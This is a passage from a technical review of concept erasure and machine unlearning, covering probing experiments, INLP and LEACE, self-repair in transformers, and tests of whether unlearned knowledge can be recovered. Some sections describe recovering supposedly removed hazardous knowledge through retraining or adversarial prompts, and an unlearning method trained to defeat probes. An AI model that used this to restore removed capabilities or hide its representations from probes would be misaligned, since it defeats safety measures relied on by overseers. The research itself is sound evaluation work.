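Samanta and colleagues then repeated the suppression with a trainable encoder, at different speeds relative to the decoder. They trained a fresh linear probe on each resulting representation:

| Encoder's learning rate relative to the decoder's | Length of e_B | AUROC of a fresh linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| 0.01 | 0.1623 | 0.806 |
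| 0.1 | 0.0126 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0.511 |

At equal rates, B's contribution shrank 87-fold, and restoring the saved bias gave an AUROC of only 0.501.

A larger weight in the probe can't make up for this, although it could when an edit shrank a whole direction. Training shrank B's column specifically. The other 15 features still occupied the same four dimensions, so a larger weight would amplify their interference too.

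B was still present after suppression. A probe made of gradient-boosted trees, which combine many simple yes-or-no rules about the four numbers, detected it with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression.

One likely reason is that many inputs are nearly empty. In about 21% of inputs (0.9¹⁵), none of the other 15 features is present. For these inputs, the representation is exactly zero if B is absent and very slightly different from zero if B is present. A reader that used only this difference and scored all other inputs at random would have an AUROC of about 0.68, which is most of what the trees achieved.

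Small random noise hides the difference between zero and almost zero. Samanta and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the representation's typical pre-suppression size. With this noise, the tree probe's AUROC fell from 0.915 before suppression to 0.502 after it.

The noise test therefore measures whether the remaining signal is large enough to survive noise of a chosen size. The real network runs without this noise, so 0.722 is the relevant score for an outsider who can read its exact activations. In this report's terms, training strongly suppressed B. Complete removal would require e_B to be exactly zero, so that the representation didn't depend on B at all.

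The networks that learned their own encoders kept more of B. The AUROC of the tree probe on these networks fell from 0.904 to 0.777 without noise, and from 0.753 to 0.585 with noise.

### Why training the other outputs weakens B

The obvious explanation for the shrinkage is the penalty on B's output. To test it, Samanta and colleagues took the 30 networks in which they had suppressed B with a frozen encoder, unfroze the encoder and trained three copies of each for 5,000 steps:

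| Training | Length of e_B | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Other 15 outputs, B present as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other 15 outputs, B always set to 0 | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

Training only the other outputs produced nearly all the shrinkage in e_B. Training only B's output, with the penalty included, shortened e_B by just 12%. When B's input was always zero, e_B had no effect on the loss and so received no gradient.

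A linear probe's AUROC can also fall when the feature's own column hasn't changed, as it did for e_B in the row with B set to 0, where AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.702. The columns for the other features had moved, which made B harder to pick out linearly, but the tree probe read it almost as well as before.

A short calculation explains why the other outputs push e_B towards zero. Take one of those outputs and let a be the error it would make without interference from B. Let ξ be B's value minus its average, v the strength of B's contribution to the representation, and c how strongly the output responds to that contribution. The average squared error is

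E[(a + cvξ)²] = E[a²] + c²v²σ²

where σ² is the variance of B's value. The cross term 2cv·E[aξ] is zero because B is independent of the other features. B therefore can't help to predict them, and any v other than zero only adds error. Gradient descent lowers the error by shrinking v.

The theorem in *Hidden not Deleted* extends this to many outputs and dimensions:

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n)·vᵀHv

Here v is the vector e_B, n is 16, and H = E[CᵀC], where the matrix C records how strongly each of the other outputs responds to each dimension of the representation. If C stays fixed, gradient descent in very small steps shrinks v exponentially along every direction that affects these outputs and leaves unchanged any part of v that affects none of them.

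Elhage and colleagues split the loss of a linear toy network into a benefit from representing each feature and a penalty for interference between features. Once the network no longer has to output B, representing B has no benefit but still causes interference.

The theorem assumes that B is independent of the other features and that neither C nor the error a changes with B. In a ReLU network, B can switch an output on or off, and training changes all the weights at once, so the formula doesn't predict the exact course of training. The experiment with the three copies is the evidence that the effect occurs in the non-linear networks.

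Independence is the hardest assumption to carry over to real concepts. If B is correlated with a retained feature, training may preserve the part of B's signal that helps predict that feature. In the biographies that Belrose and colleagues used, gender is associated with profession, so continued training on professions could well keep some information about gender.

### A saved bias and a tiny transformer

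Bias restoration needs a bias value from an earlier copy of the network. Someone who has only the suppressed network would have to find a suitable value another way, perhaps by trying several on labelled examples. Samanta and colleagues didn't test this. They present the method as a way to study the mechanism, and their features are random numbers with no meaning.

The experiment closest to a language model used a transformer with a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The researchers trained its output layer to avoid one token and then raised that token's bias. Over 15 runs, the token's average probability rose from 0.31% to 0.35%. But raising a token's bias raises its probability on every input, and the experiment had no matched inputs on which the token should have stayed unlikely. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't show selective recovery, and they ran no test on a full-scale language model.

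## Does a change in the model's behaviour show that information was removed?

A change in behaviour is not enough to show removal, because Samanta and colleagues' toy network stopped reporting feature B although its representation hadn't changed. Interpretability researchers more often assume removal than infer it from behaviour. After erasing a concept, they take any loss of performance as evidence that the network used the concept. This inference can be wrong whether or not behaviour changes.

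### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned this reasoning into a method. If BERT uses a property such as part of speech to predict words, erasing it should make the predictions worse. So if the predictions stay as good as before, the property probably doesn't matter much for the task.

"Amnesic Probing" tested six properties: dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object), fine part-of-speech tags, coarse part-of-speech tags, labels for names of people and places, whether a word starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. For each property, it ran INLP on BERT's last layer until a linear classifier scored within one point of always guessing the most common label. It then passed the edited representations to BERT's word-prediction layer and counted how often that layer chose the right word.

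Any large edit can hurt a network, so "Amnesic Probing" includes two controls. The first deletes as many random directions as INLP did. If accuracy falls just as far, the loss is no evidence that BERT used the property. The second restores the true label by attaching 32 numbers that identify it to each edited representation and retraining the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the loss. Otherwise, INLP must have deleted something else too.

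The table shows results for hidden words, which BERT must predict from context. Without an edit, BERT gets 57.0% of them right in the dataset used for the first three properties and 57.7% in the dataset used for the others.

| Property | Directions deleted | Linear probe before the edit (most common label) | Word accuracy after INLP | After random deletion | After INLP, true label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
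| Dependency label | 820 | 71.2% (11.4%) | 4.7% | 4.7% | 20.5% |
| Fine part of speech | 675 | 78.3% (13.2%) | 6.0% | 24.7% | 59.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 84.4% (31.8%) | 33.3% | 54.6% | 66.5% |
| Names | 95 | 90.7% (86.1%) | 48.4% | 56.9% | 60.4% |
| Phrase start | 35 | 85.5% (59.3%) | 56.9% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Phrase end | 52 | 83.2% (58.5%) | 56.2% | 57.3% | 60.8% |

The clearest result is for coarse part of speech, where INLP lowered accuracy in predicting the hidden word by 24 points and random deletion lowered it by only 2. With INLP, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. English has few conjunctions, so knowing that the hidden word is a conjunction nearly identifies it. In some sentences, the edited network replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

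A linear probe can detect phrase boundaries well, but erasing them lowered the model's score by at most 1.5 points. Across the six properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much erasing it lowered the score.

"Amnesic Probing" also lists dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction, but this is much less certain. INLP produced 820 directions for these labels, more than BERT's 768 dimensions, because it adds one direction per label in every round and some repeat earlier ones. The edit and its random control both deleted everything, so accuracy was 4.7% after each. In a second experiment, where BERT could see the word it had to predict, INLP lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%. Random deletion lowered it to 12.3%, so the size of the edit could explain nearly all of the loss.

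Several restored-label scores are higher than BERT's original accuracy because the true label of a hidden word gives the network information it could previously only predict. A network could therefore lose other useful information and still appear to recover fully. When the words were visible, adding the labels to *unedited* representations and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, to about 97% or 98%. That is a fairer target than BERT's original accuracy, and the restored network reached only 92.7% after the fine part-of-speech tags were erased.

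### Damage to correlated information

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* raises a stronger objection to amnesic probing, which is that INLP can damage a classifier that never used the concept. The paper proves that a probe for one concept may put weight on another concept's features, even when the first concept's features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

The proof concerns classifiers that maximize their margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on classes that a linear boundary can separate. Suppose a representation has one number for gender and one for profession, and these four people are equally common:

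| Person | Gender number | Profession number | Profession number after one projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman, lawyer | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Man, teacher | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| Man, lawyer | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The gender number alone separates all the women from the men, with a margin of 1. But a probe that gives both numbers equal weight has a margin of 1.41, so training selects it. Projecting out that probe's direction changes the profession number to half the difference between profession and gender. A classifier that used only the sign of the profession number was always right before the edit, but afterwards it does no better than chance on half the people. Amnesic probing would treat this loss as evidence that the classifier had used gender.

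The edit also makes the classifier depend on gender. The two teachers had the same profession number before the projection, but now the woman has 0 and the man has 2.

Both controls can support the false conclusion. If these two numbers were part of a representation with hundreds of dimensions, deleting one random direction would barely affect them. Restoring the gender label, by adding +1 for women and −1 for men to the edited profession number, gives back the original number exactly. A second round of INLP would delete the rest of the profession information, and restoring the label would then no longer recover it.

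The paper tested the prediction on classifiers trained only on examples with the same value of the concept, so that the concept couldn't help them learn the task. It then froze each classifier and applied INLP to its input. One synthetic task was to detect number words in a sentence, with sentence length as the concept. Accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every degree of correlation between the task and the concept.

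RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, was tested on three tasks, each with a different concept erased. The concept was negation words for detecting contradictions between sentences, gender for detecting mentions of other users in tweets, and race for detecting sentiment in tweets. Accuracy on the contradiction task fell to chance unless the task and concept labels were uncorrelated. On both tweet tasks, it fell below 60%. Accuracy generally fell sooner when the labels were more strongly correlated.

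Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic data, when the two labels agreed in 80% of cases, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before INLP.

LEACE avoids the mistake in the four-person example. The average woman and the average man there differ only in the gender number, so LEACE doesn't change the profession number. But if more women than men were teachers, the averages would differ in profession too. Linear guardedness requires equal averages, so every eraser that achieves it would then have to change the profession number, even if the classifier using that number never used gender.

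The choice of eraser affects the results on BERT too. *LEACE* reports a repeat of amnesic probing that erased part of speech from one layer at a time, with the words visible. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict part of speech above chance. INLP hurt word prediction most at layer 6. LEACE deleted only 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8, and hurt word prediction most at layer 11. If the smaller edit is the better guide, a researcher using only INLP would have placed BERT's main use of part of speech in the wrong part of the network.

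A common reply is to *change* the concept instead of erasing it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable* recommends pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, such as the same sentence with and without a negation. A researcher can then compare the network's answers on each pair without an eraser. The experiment on sentence length detected the new dependence this way. The method works only if the pairs are natural and cover the ways the concept appears, and for a concept such as the writer's gender, it is hard to know which words to change.

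Edits to the representation can also change a concept rather than erase it, and Canby and colleagues found that such edits scored better on their measures than erasure did. These edits keep the network closer to states it normally encounters. But AlterRep, which scored highest, moves the representation along the directions INLP finds. If INLP's gender directions also partly encode profession, AlterRep will change profession along with gender.

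### Copies, reconstruction and self-repair

Unchanged behaviour is just as ambiguous, since the network may get the concept from somewhere else. Attention can carry it to other words before the edit, as Lasri and colleagues found for grammatical number. Later layers can also rebuild it from information the edit didn't remove.

Elazar and colleagues saw signs that later layers can recover an erased property when they erased coarse part of speech from one layer and trained fresh probes on the layers after it. When the words were visible, the later probes were only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy after erasure at any of the first seven layers. INLP deletes only what a linear classifier can read, and the edited vectors probably still identified most words, so later layers could work out the part of speech again. When the word was hidden, later probes scored between 32.7% and 42.1% after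 erasure at layer 2, not far above the 31.8% accuracy from guessing.

Later layers can also compensate for a lost contribution without recovering the concept itself. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running sum, which the final step turns into a score for every possible next word. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways:

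- The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred word at the final step.
- The *total effect* is how much that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output for a different prompt, and all later layers respond to the change.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected, because the replacement also deprives later layers of information, which should make the total effect at least as large. In one example, when the attention output at layer 18 was replaced, the attention output at layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some later layers that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues describe these examples as largely anecdotal.

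Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text and in single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They define

self-repair = Δscore − Δdirect effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, and replacing the head's output lowers that score by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers measured self-repair on a million tokens (words or parts of words) in Pythia-1B, and also in other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the network predicted the next word better without the head.

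Part of the repair comes from normalization, a step that divides the running sum by its typical size S. If S falls to S′ after the replacement, the score changes by

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · Δdirect effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head's contribution is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, less than half the 0.5 drop expected without rescaling, even though no later layer has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization could account for perhaps 30% of self-repair. An eraser that sets part of a representation to zero usually also shrinks the representation, so normalization can enlarge what remains and offset some of the edit.

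*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers react to each other even when nobody has removed anything. In five of the seven families of open-weight language models it examined, including Llama 3 and Gemma, layers in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they cancelled it, the next layer pushed in the same direction as the missing contribution, most strongly in early layers. They caution that cancelling a whole contribution puts the model in an unnatural state, and that this response may be a separate self-repair effect.

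They also estimated how a layer responds to a small change Δ in its input along different directions. If the layer adds kΔ, the following layer receives a change of (1 + k)Δ. The values of k clustered around −1 and 0.5 for the fifty directions along which the previous layer's contribution was strongest, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. At k = −1, the layer cancels the change, so a small edit there could leave the output almost the same even if a probe at the edited layer found a clear effect. At k = 0.5, the layer makes the change 1.5 times as large. The calculation is a local approximation, so it may not hold for an edit as large as erasing a concept.

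These three studies replaced or rescaled the outputs of layers and heads, and none erased a concept. They show that networks can mask the effect of an edit, but they don't measure how often this happens after concept erasure.

### Erasing the concept at every layer

To stop later layers from restoring a concept, one can erase it from all of them. The method in *LEACE*, concept scrubbing, goes through the network in order:

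1. Run a large sample of text up to the first layer's input and fit LEACE there.
2. Apply the edit and pass the edited representations through the layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit on the result, and repeat up to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes what the next layer receives. If all the edits were fitted on the original network and then applied together, the later ones might no longer match their inputs. INLP is unsuitable for this procedure because it deletes so much at each layer that the output would become gibberish.

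The researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the edits and another 4 million to test them. They measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. As a control, they deleted as many random directions at every layer as LEACE deletes. They also tried SAL, an earlier linear eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates.

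| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
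| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The researchers conclude that language models rely heavily on part-of-speech information that a linear reader can extract. The comparison with random directions supports this, but the sizes of the losses are hard to interpret. The last column shows the score of a predictor that ignores context and knows only how common each token is. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than this predictor after scrubbing. Losing part-of-speech information can't explain that, since a model without any grammar could still predict common words. The edits must also have put these networks in states that their later layers couldn't handle.

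Erasing the same property with SAL caused even larger losses. The researchers note that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much the models depend on part of speech. LEACE probably leads to an overestimate too, but a smaller one.

A model could still use a concept despite scrubbing. Each layer is non-linear, so it could reconstruct the concept from information that LEACE leaves behind and use it before the next edit. If scrubbing a concept had no effect on a model's output, this would be better evidence that the model doesn't use the concept than a single-layer edit could provide, but it would not be proof.

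### Matching the size of a random edit

Deleting the same number of random directions isn't always a fair control, because some directions carry much more of a representation's variation than others. In Razdan and Balamurugan's comparison, deleting one direction with LEACE changed the representations nearly four times as much as deleting a random one. Part of the difference between LEACE and its control could therefore come from the size of the edit.

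An energy-matched control addresses this. Energy usually means squared length, so the random edit should change the representations by as much as the eraser does. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, used such a control when erasing negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from BERT with LEACE. The score was the relative reduction in distance between the representations of minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ as little as possible apart from the concept:

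| Concept | Layer 3: LEACE (random) | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3.2% (−0.2%) | 3.0% (−0.3%) | 6.8% (−0.3%) | 9.9% (0.1%) |
| Sentiment | 2.6% (−0.3%) | 3.2% (−0.7%) | 7.2% (−0.1%) | 6.8% (0.1%) |
| Entailment | 0.1% (−0.4%) | 1.7% (−0.2%) | 3.9% (−0.2%) | 3.1% (0.1%) |

The random edits barely moved the pairs closer together, so the size of the edit doesn't explain LEACE's effect. But this score measures distances inside the network, not its behaviour. In a separate test where BERT ranked sentence pairs, erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%, but across the deeper layers erasure slightly improved accuracy on average. Billa treats the erasure results only as supporting evidence.

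Comparing the edit with a random edit of the same size also can't separate the effect of losing a concept from the effect of losing whatever is correlated with it. In the four-person example, the gender edit damaged the profession number, but a random edit of the same size would probably leave that number mostly intact.

### Combining the probe and the behavioural test

Only the probe gives direct evidence about whether information was removed at the edited layer, while the behavioural test gives evidence about whether the model uses it. The table applies when the probe is newly trained and has passed a positive control, and when the behavioural test compares the edit with a random edit of the same size.

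| | Behaviour changes more than under the random edit | Behaviour doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| **The probe still recovers the concept** | The edit didn't remove the concept for this kind of reader. It did change something that the output depends on, which could be the concept's signal or information correlated with it. | The edit didn't remove the concept for this kind of reader, and at most suppressed it. The model may still be using the concept, so the result is no evidence against use. |
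| **The probe fails** | The result supports removal for this kind of reader at this layer, down to the weakest signal that the probe could have found. The model may have used the concept, but only if damage to correlated information doesn't explain the change. | The result supports removal within the same limits. The output didn't need the concept in this form at this layer, but the model may have used a copy, rebuilt the concept or compensated for its loss. |

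## Do recovery tests show what an edited model still contains?

Probes read an edited network without changing it, whereas recovery tests change its inputs, activations or weights and check whether the erased concept comes back. If it does, the network may have kept the concept, or the test may have supplied it. In Samanta and colleagues' toy network, restoring a single bias brought feature B back. It was safe to conclude that the network had kept B, because one fixed number can't carry information about which inputs contain B. Most recovery tests supply far more than one number, and some supply the erased information itself.

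### What the model kept and what the test added

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an edited language model still contains Aidan Li's birth year. The tester trains the model on the sentence "Aidan Li was born in 1965", asks for the year and gets the right answer. A model with no earlier information about Aidan Li would also answer correctly after this training, so the test doesn't show whether the edited model had kept the year.

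Let M be the edited model, T everything the test adds to it, and Z the answer that the test tries to recover. The information about Z in the model and the test together splits into two parts:

I(M, T; Z) = I(T; Z) + I(M; Z | T)

A successful recovery shows that the left side is large, but only a last term above zero is evidence that the model retained the information. If T alone determines the answer, the last term is zero no matter how much the model retained.

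Researchers can estimate how much of the recovered information came from the edited model, rather than from the test, by running the same test on a control model that never had the information. If the control recovers the concept equally well, the information came from the test. If the edited model does better, the difference probably comes from information it kept.

### Features borrowed from the original model

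Jang and colleagues applied a recovery test to 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. They started from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained to recognize thousands of kinds of object in the labelled photographs of ImageNet-21K. They fine-tuned it on two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, then made it unlearn the bird class from CIFAR-10 and the gas pump class from ImageNette.

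They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that best distinguished each class, and kept 20 for birds and 40 for gas pumps. Deleting the bird features from the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 points, depending on the layer, and hardly affected the other classes.

The test runs the same photograph through the original model and the unlearned one. For each selected feature j, it replaces the unlearned model's value with

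ĥ[j] = h_unl[j] + α(h_orig[j] − h_unl[j])

and lets the unlearned model's remaining layers finish the classification. A strength α of 1 would restore the original value. Jang and colleagues used 10, which goes far past it. If a bird feature was 2.0 in the original model and 1.5 in the unlearned one, the test sets it to 6.5.

These are some of the results for birds:

| Unlearning method | Accuracy on birds | After restoration at layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
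|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without birds | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Training on birds with random labels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bad-T (imitating an incompetent network) | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| CF-K (further training of the last layers) | 12.2% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 27.2% |
| EU-K (resetting the last layers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On both datasets, the same eight of the 12 methods exceeded 80% at at least one layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress a class, while EU-K deletes it.

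But the restored values come from running the original model on the same photograph that the unlearned model has to classify. The original model recognizes birds almost perfectly, so those values nearly determine the answer, and I(M; Z | T) is close to zero for every method. A high score shows that the later layers can still turn a strong bird signal into the answer "bird", but not whether the unlearned model's own layer contained that signal.

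The retrained model started from the pretrained network and trained only on the other nine classes, yet the test "restored" birds in 95.7% to 99.6% of cases. For gas pumps, the figure rose from 43.4% at layer 8 to 99.0% at layer 10. Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which they say taught the network robust features for these objects that retraining doesn't remove.

Unlearning can aim to remove the influence of the CIFAR-10 bird photographs or to stop the representation from distinguishing birds from other objects. A model retrained without the photographs meets the first aim by definition, but probably not the second. A newly trained probe could test the second aim without using anything from the original model.

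Pretraining also doesn't explain how the retrained model connected bird features to the output labelled "bird", because its training on the other classes never rewarded that output. Perhaps a signal amplified this much looks unlike any of the nine classes it learned, so the model defaults to "bird". Injecting bird features into photographs of trucks would help check this. If the model then answers "bird", the test is measuring the effect of the injection. Repeating the test at α = 1 would show how much the result depends on the amplification.

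### Why a score of 0% doesn't show deletion

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced EU-k and CF-k. EU-k resets the last k layers of a network to random values and retrains them on the data to be kept. CF-k trains the same layers further without resetting them. *Machine unlearning through fine-grained model parameters perturbation* (2024) describes both methods the same way and specifies that all earlier layers stay fixed.

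If layer 8 lies below the reset, EU-K hasn't changed it or anything before it. The original and unlearned models compute identical values there, so h_orig[j] − h_unl[j] is zero, provided that the procedure matches each feature with itself. The difference is still zero after multiplying by 10, so the test injects nothing and the model's answers don't change. Its score of 0% would be compatible with layer 8 still holding all the bird information it held in the original model.

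Whether this happened depends on k, which Jang and colleagues don't report. If k was large enough for the reset to include layers 8 to 10, the differences weren't zero. But the reset layers were trained from random starting values, so they may encode birds differently and fail to respond to features from the old network. The 0% result doesn't establish that the information is gone in either case.

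The result for CF-K is also strange. If layer 8 was frozen, the injection should have left accuracy at 12.2%, but accuracy fell to 0.1%. The procedure also passes the representation through a sparse autoencoder, whose imperfect reconstruction might alone have caused the drop. Encoding and decoding the representation without changing any feature would show how much damage the reconstruction does.

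Goel and colleagues' own test avoids borrowing from the original model. They swap the labels of some training images from two classes, such as cats and dogs, and train a network on the altered data. They then apply an unlearning method to remove the influence of the mislabelled images and count how often the network still confuses the two classes. If it confuses them more often than a network retrained without those images, that is evidence that their influence remains.

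With this test, they found that changing the last layer alone removed only a small fraction of the information about the deleted images. The earlier layers still carried some of it. If k was small, then, EU-k's 0% may not mean that the information was deleted. EU-k still did better than several popular methods in Goel and colleagues' comparison, so the weakness is in the restoration test, not necessarily in the method.

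### Retraining on some facts and testing others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) test whether a model can recover forgotten facts without being shown them again. They divide the facts into two groups, T and V, chosen so that knowing one fact doesn't help anyone guess another. After applying an unlearning method meant to remove both groups, the tester retrains the model on T only and measures its accuracy on V.

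Knowing the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out. So if retraining an edited model on the first fact brings back the second, that second fact must still have been in the weights. Retraining works here by undoing a general suppression of this kind of fact.

One standard for removal is that the unlearned weights have zero mutual information with the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the correct year had been 1949, a method that removes the fact completely would have produced the same weights, apart from random variation in training.

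This standard concerns the weights, but a probe tests only the representations they produce for particular inputs. An edit can keep an answer out of the representations for ordinary questions while leaving it in the weights. Deeb and Roger point out that probes perform poorly on models edited with RMU, a method that scrambles the representations of harmful text, yet adversarial prompts can still extract the knowledge.

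They ran most of their experiments on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Three of their datasets contained knowledge from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions about hazardous topics from which they had removed near-duplicates. They compared RMU with gradient difference, which raises the model's error on the facts to forget and lowers it on other text, and with a method that trains the model on wrong answers.

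The main measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three datasets when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other knowledge by no more than 5%. Retraining still brought back much of the lost accuracy on the historical dates after RMU had reduced the model's accuracy on other knowledge to only 25%.

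The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25% right on average. If the original model scored 80%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of 70.4%, which is about 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing. That is still strong evidence that most of the knowledge remained.

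### Independent facts and a never-taught control

Deeb and Roger couldn't run a never-taught control on the dates because nobody has a version of Llama 3 that never learned any history. They ran one on a fourth dataset, which paired randomly generated names with random birth years. A model that had never seen these pairs reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T. Part of its small lead over 25% probably comes from choosing the training settings and stopping point that scored best on V.

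Deeb and Roger first taught Llama 3 all the birthdays and then applied the unlearning methods. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers it was below 35%, which may be no better than guessing. They suspect that facts are easier to remove when learned in fine-tuning because it stores them more superficially than pretraining does. If so, researchers who test unlearning on newly taught facts will overestimate how well it works on facts learned in pretraining.

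An earlier version of the paper reported that retraining did recover these birthdays after unlearning, but its dataset accidentally included a few names more than once, with different birthdays. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery after gradient difference and training on wrong answers mostly disappeared. Apparently, even a small overlap between T and V can change the conclusion.

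As a positive control, they also made a model whose knowledge was hidden but certainly still there. They froze the second half of the network's layers and trained the first half on the birthdays until accuracy reached 98%. Then they froze the first half and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping others. The first half couldn't have lost anything, because its weights no longer changed.

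This lowered accuracy to 35% on the birthdays the model was meant to forget and 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the birthdays it was meant to forget then raised accuracy on the rest of that group to 83%. So the test can detect hidden facts even when the model has learned to hide only some birthdays.

Deeb and Roger's recovery test could still miss hidden facts if each had its own block somewhere in the network, because undoing the blocks on the facts in T might leave the facts in V blocked. They therefore don't treat failed recovery as proof of removal. Their test also needs facts that are independent of each other, which makes it hard to apply to a skill such as programming, or to a concept such as gender that affects many examples at once.

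### Relearning the forgotten data

A more common test is to fine-tune the unlearned model on the data it should have forgotten, then measure its performance on that data. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* to sort unlearning into four types, depending on whether relearning reverses it and whether it damages other knowledge. Their ideal is irreversible unlearning that leaves other knowledge intact.

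In one experiment, they sent the 6-billion-parameter language model Yi-6B 100 successive requests to forget text, using gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the model's error on that text. Higher learning rates mean larger changes. They then fine-tuned the model on all the text it should have forgotten:

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning: text to forget / text to keep | Accuracy after relearning: text to forget / text to keep | Mean PCA distance on the text to forget, before → after relearning |
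|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% / 14.4% | 80.8% / 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% / 6.2% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0% / 0% | 2.1% / 1.8% | 133 → 105 |

Before unlearning, the two accuracies were 78.9% and 65.5%.

At the two lower rates, the model recovered completely, but relearning trained it on the same text used to test it. Its accuracy on that text rose slightly above the original model's. Xu, Yue and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may improve the model's representations. A simpler explanation is that the model got extra training on the test text. Separating these explanations would require giving the original model the same extra training.

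Accuracy on the text to keep is better evidence of retention. At the middle rate, it rose from 6.2% to 65.0% after relearning on only the text to forget. Such brief training could hardly have retaught the model everything else, so unlearning must have suppressed much of its general ability without removing it. This doesn't establish that the model also retained the text to forget.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* has an even clearer example of relearning that seems to teach. In that study, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a language model could continue news articles that it should have forgotten. They then fine-tuned it briefly on a small part of the forgotten material and measured again:

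| Method | Match with the articles after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

NPO trains the model to avoid the forgotten text, SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and SAM adds protection against relearning. After relearning, two of the models reproduced the articles better than the original model, which scored 56.3, so they probably learned some of the text, or at least a tendency to recite it, during the test. The relearned scores therefore can't directly measure what survived unlearning.

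Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, PARS, trains the model to defeat probes in several of its layers, and it resisted relearning best. In the text, they claim a 61% reduction relative to SAM, but the scores of 41.3 for SAM and 26.8 for PARS give a 35% reduction.

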